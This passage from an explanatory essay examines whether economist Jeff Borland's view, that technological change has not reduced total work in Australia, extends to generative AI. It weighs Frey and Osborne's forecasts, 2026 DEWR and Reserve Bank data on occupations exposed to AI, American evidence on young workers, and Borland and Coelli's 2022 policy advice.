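Osborne and Frey also compared their figure with the decline of farming, which employed over 40 per cent of the American workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent. The comparison makes 47 per cent look less extreme. It also fits Borland's argument, because those farm jobs disappeared over a century without work running out.

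After ChatGPT appeared, Frey and Osborne acknowledged in a 2023 article, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, that AI could now do social and creative tasks they had considered safe ten years earlier. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear, but thought that in-person relationships, original ideas and high-stakes physical work such as driving would remain difficult to automate.

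They did not expect widespread job displacement. They compared generative AI with Uber, which, with the help of satellite navigation, let people without a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets compete for passengers. Drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent when Uber entered a city, but the number of jobs did not fall. They argued that generative AI would similarly help average writers and designers undercut better ones. They doubted that demand for content would grow much as it became cheaper, because people have limited time to consume it. Borland's argument that people always want more can still hold, but only if people spend the savings on other things that need human labour.

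Frey and Osborne warned that making a job easier can be a step towards eliminating it. The first electric street lights had individual switches, which made lamplighting so simple that children could do it. Demand for lamplighters collapsed when engineers moved control of the lights to substations. Frey and Osborne thought generative AI was unlikely to bring about a similar change soon, partly because the models of 2023 might already be close to their limits. Models have since advanced far beyond that level, which removes one of their main reasons for expecting AI to assist workers without replacing them.

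More recently, Frey has said that new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity (Partridge, 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an interview for MoneyWeek). If AI raises productivity only slightly, firms have less reason to replace people with it, but the price cuts that could create jobs elsewhere will also be smaller.

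## Does the argument hold for generative AI?

A search found no public statements by Borland about generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to late 2026. Any answer to whether the earlier argument extends to generative AI therefore rests on the argument itself and recent data, and may not reflect Borland's view.

Borland came closest as one of 13 authors of a March 2023 report, *2023 State of the Future of Work* (Ruppanner, Churchill and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that automation and AI would create jobs as well as destroy them, and cited an estimate that automation would eliminate 7 to 11 per cent of Australian jobs. But a report with 13 authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Three project directors signed its opening letter, which predicts that some jobs will disappear and others will emerge, but Borland did not. According to a University of Melbourne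 press release, *Australian workers exhausted, unprepared for technology-driven future of work, report says*, the report's survey of 1,400 workers took place in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

*Understanding how the Australian labour market works* (Borland 2024) is a talk to a 2025 workshop, published in a journal issue dated 2024. In a table of what drives the labour market, Borland lists technological change, alongside climate change and demography, as a driver with "slowly evolving and continuous incremental permanent impacts". The talk does not discuss AI, so this describes how technology usually works and is not a forecast.

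The University of Melbourne lists no recent work by Borland with AI in its title. It does list his 2026 report on the labour market in the COVID-19 era and his 2026 article on how much more graduates earn. A 2025 radio interview, 2SER's *Why Australia's Rising Unemployment Rate Might Be A Good Thing*, covered a rise in unemployment to 4.3 per cent.

### What generative AI changes

In the 2022 paper, Borland and Coelli treated professional work as harder to automate than routine tasks, because much of it is hard to write out as instructions. Generative AI doesn't need those instructions, because it learns patterns that nobody has written down from enormous numbers of examples. It can draft a contract or write a computer program even though no lawyer or programmer could list every rule for doing so well.

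The technology therefore reaches the non-routine cognitive jobs that had grown most and that many people had moved into as routine work declined. If AI reduces demand for workers in these jobs as well, more people will have to look for work in areas such as care, cleaning and construction. The Nightly's *SEEK data reveals AI boom could create more entry level jobs* reports an analysis of job advertisements that also predicts the early effects of generative AI will appear mostly in non-routine cognitive jobs, partly because earlier machines have already reduced the share of routine ones.

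AI can reduce the need for professionals even if its work is worse than theirs. Suppose a consultant takes 10 hours to write a report and charges $80 an hour, so the report costs $800. AI can draft the report for $20, but the consultant needs 3 hours to check each draft and has to rewrite 30 per cent of them from scratch. (All these numbers are invented.) With AI, the average report takes 6 hours of the consultant's time, 3 for checking and 3 for rewriting, and costs $500.

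The firm saves money as long as it discards fewer than about two-thirds of the drafts. It must sell 67 per cent more reports to keep the consultant working the same hours. If it cuts its price in line with its costs, clients must spend about 4 per cent more on reports in total than before. If they don't, the consultant loses hours, and any replacement work has to come from whatever clients buy with the money they save.

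### The conditions behind the earlier argument

Borland's confidence that work will not run out depends on workers learning the skills employers want, as he acknowledged in the overview of the 2017 poll. Australian workers had decades to adapt to the shift away from middle-paid jobs, which was slow and fairly steady. Further education may also help workers less with generative AI, which does some of what graduates do. Junior lawyers and programmers learn partly by doing the simpler work, so an employer that gives this work to AI saves money now but may have fewer experienced staff to hire later.

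New tasks must also appear, and people must do them better or more cheaply than AI does. Checking AI's output is one such task now, but it will take less time if AI becomes more reliable. In the hiring example from the 2022 paper, a person still makes the decision, but generative AI can recommend whom to hire and give reasons. Whether people keep making that decision may then depend less on what AI can do than on the law and on whether employers trust AI.

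Finally, the savings from AI must lead people to buy more of something that needs human labour. This condition looks the most likely to hold for now, because households can spend the money on care, meals, repairs and other services that a language model cannot supply. But if many former office workers compete for jobs in these services, wages could fall even if total hours worked do not.

The federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) distinguishes the same three effects of technology on jobs as Borland and Coelli. DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) cites their 2022 finding that reinstatement and productivity effects have consistently offset displacement in Australia. DEWR treats the net effect of AI as a question that only data can settle, and does not assume that this pattern will continue.

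### Australian jobs since ChatGPT

The July 2026 report found no broad upheaval in the labour market. In February 2026 unemployment was 4.2 per cent, lower than at any time in the decade before COVID-19, and 64.0 per cent of the population had a job, above the pre-pandemic average. A measure of underutilisation that counts the extra hours people want to work was 5.5 per cent, also low by past standards. Borland and Coelli prefer a different measure, hours worked per capita, but a large fall in the total amount of work should have shown up in at least one of these three.

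DEWR also found that the pace of structural change had not risen. The occupational mix of employment had been changing more slowly since late 2022, at a rate still within its usual range from before the pandemic, both for young workers and for the whole workforce. On these two tests, generative AI looks like the earlier technologies that Borland and Coelli studied.

Their turnover test, which relies on how long people have been in their jobs, is less suitable here. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the average time in a job will rise, and the test will point to stability. DEWR found that the hiring rate had slowed but did not consider this enough to show that AI was disrupting the labour market.

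Differences between occupations give more cause for concern. DEWR used scores from Jobs and Skills Australia to rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work generative AI could automate. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent (about 1.7 per cent a year) in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent (about 2.8 per cent a year) in the least exposed fifth. Hours worked and job advertisements also grew more slowly in highly exposed occupations. Unemployment rose more among people who had previously worked in the most exposed occupations than among other workers.

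The most exposed occupations were still gaining jobs overall. Some of the gap probably predates ChatGPT, because these occupations include filing clerks, keyboard operators and telemarketers, whose work was declining long before its release. Routine cognitive jobs as a whole have kept losing employment share at about the same rate as before.

To allow for such trends, DEWR built a statistical model from quarterly data on 355 occupations since February 2015. DEWR used it to estimate whether employment growth in more exposed occupations slowed after November 2022 relative to their earlier trend. For an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average, the model estimates that employment in February 2026 was about 2 per cent below that trend.

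The estimate holds up when DEWR excludes particular occupations, and when it adjusts for each occupation's past sensitivity to the business cycle. But it is no longer statistically significant when DEWR uses either of two other measures of AI exposure, or excludes the COVID-19 period from the baseline. DEWR concluded that the result justifies further monitoring but is not clear evidence that AI has reduced employment.

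Even a reliable estimate of this kind would not show the effect on total employment, because the model compares occupations with one another. Suppose AI allows a bank to employ fewer clerks, and its customers spend the money they save on restaurant meals. Exposed occupations shrink and less exposed ones grow, so the gap between them widens, although the total amount of work may be unchanged. We would expect this pattern if Borland and Coelli's argument is right. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in every occupation, the model would show no effect.

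The exposure scores describe what AI could do, and DEWR has no data on which employers use it. Major (2026), in the Reserve Bank of Australia staff note *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, reports that the scores come from a method published in 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so the scores may understate how much professional work it can now do. Major also notes that the occupations most open to automation tend to be those where AI could help workers most, which makes it hard to predict whether exposure will raise or lower demand for these occupations.

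### Applying Borland's checks for cause and effect

In the 2025 talk, Borland said that when an experiment is impossible, researchers can test a causal explanation by working out what else should be true if it is right, then checking whether it is. Borland used this method to reject the claim that Australians were leaving work in a "great resignation" during the pandemic. If they had been, the share of people working or looking for work should have fallen, but it rose from 65.7 per cent just before the pandemic to 66.6 per cent in December 2022.

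One of Borland's checks is timing, since a cause has to come before its effect. The Australian evidence is fairly consistent with AI playing a role. DEWR's quarterly estimates show a clearer negative relationship recently than just after ChatGPT appeared, as one would expect if employers took time to adopt the technology. But the estimates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

If AI is affecting employment, greater exposure to it should also have a larger effect. The case that AI is having an effect is weakest on this point, because the relationship between exposure and employment depends on which measure of exposure DEWR uses. If the effect were already strong, several reasonable measures should show it.

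Borland also recommends checking the groups that should be affected first if the explanation is right. For AI, these are probably young people looking for their first office jobs, since employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment in Australia has grown slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among those aged 25 and over. Unemployment among young graduates is still low, and a larger share of those with jobs are in occupations that require a degree.

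Those figures cover young people in general, not just those in exposed occupations. DEWR cites a 2026 working paper by Gross, based on Australian administrative records, which found some signs of lower hiring rates among younger workers in exposed occupations, though earnings and hiring in those occupations overall were no worse than elsewhere. In November 2026, Major likewise reported tentative signs of weakness in exposed occupations, particularly for younger workers, but little evidence that AI had materially disrupted the labour market. Weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations is consistent with the general figures if those who cannot get one kind of job are finding another, as they did when German manufacturers adopted robots.

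### The American evidence

The decline in work for young people is easier to see in the United States. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used payroll records to track employment by age. Employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations such as customer service, but stayed fairly stable or kept growing among older workers in the same occupations. This comparison helps because a general fall in demand for customer service should have affected older workers too.

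Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, which weakens the case that generative AI was the cause. DEWR also cites Lambert and Schindler, who suggest that working from home could account for the decline. Working from home is common in occupations exposed to AI, and may favour established staff over beginners who need to learn from colleagues.

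Clinton Free, writing for the University of Sydney (2026) in April, sees a wider shift in American job growth from white-collar to blue-collar work. White-collar work had led growth for decades, but Free calculated that blue-collar employment had gained about one million more jobs than white-collar employment over the previous three years. Blue-collar employment grew modestly while white-collar employment fell slightly. The gains were mostly in construction, maintenance and other work that current AI cannot easily do.

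This is the reverse of the long shift towards professional work, and it is what one would expect if AI were reducing demand for office workers. But a million jobs is less than 1 per cent of American employment, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as a surge in building or technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Borland has also always accepted that technology changes which jobs people do, so Free's figures would contradict his central argument only if manual work grew by less than office work shrank. DEWR quotes a 2026 study by Gimbel and colleagues that found no "discernible disruption" in the broader American labour market since ChatGPT.

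Free's more serious challenge is that the transition may be more abrupt than earlier ones, partly because AI is developing at an unprecedented pace. Borland and Coelli's evidence comes from technologies that spread over decades, which gave workers time to retrain and young people time to choose different careers. It offers little guidance about a technology that could reach many professions within a few years.

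Forecasts differ widely. DEWR contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to heavily affect only 5 per cent of jobs over ten years, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Australian data to February 2026 are much closer to Acemoglu's forecast. But they cover little more than three years since ChatGPT appeared, and employers need time to reorganise work around a new tool.

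### The policy advice of 2022

Borland and Coelli wanted governments to encourage new technology, which they regarded as the only long-term source of growth in productivity and average living standards. They advised training people in the skills to use it and removing unjustified barriers, such as occupational licensing rules that prevent better ways of working. They acknowledged that training is hard to plan because nobody can reliably forecast which skills employers will need. Immigration can fill short-term gaps, but an employer that can always recruit from abroad has less reason to train local workers.

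They also warned that firms can automate too much. If the tax system favours spending on machines over wages, a firm may replace a worker even when the machine is no cheaper before tax. For example, suppose a worker and a software subscription each cost $60,000 a year before tax, but payroll tax adds $3,000 to the cost of the worker. The firm saves $3,000 a year by automating, but production is no cheaper for society as a whole.

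Borland and Coelli recommended that people who lose their jobs get help finding new work and an adequate safety net. They thought past efforts had fallen short partly because governments would not spend enough, and suggested modelling more intensive help on America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supports and retrains workers displaced by imports. They raised the question of whether JobSeeker, Australia's unemployment payment, is adequate, and noted that others want a universal basic income to be seriously considered. They saw very high earnings as a matter for tax policy, and suggested that badly paid work on digital platforms might need regulation.

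Some of this advice suits generative AI without much change. But AI affects entry-level hiring first, and a program for people who have lost jobs may miss graduates who were never hired. Subsidised traineeships or hiring credits would reach these graduates more directly.

Borland and Coelli also wrote that policy reform "can afford to be gradual", because changes in the labour market had been "evolutionary, not revolutionary". That advice depends on change continuing at close to its past pace. They advised readers to consider different scenarios, and for generative AI these should include one in which employers cut professional hiring within a few years. If that happened, a government could raise unemployment payments quickly, but it would need to start preparing new training places earlier, because these require teachers, courses and employers willing to take people on.
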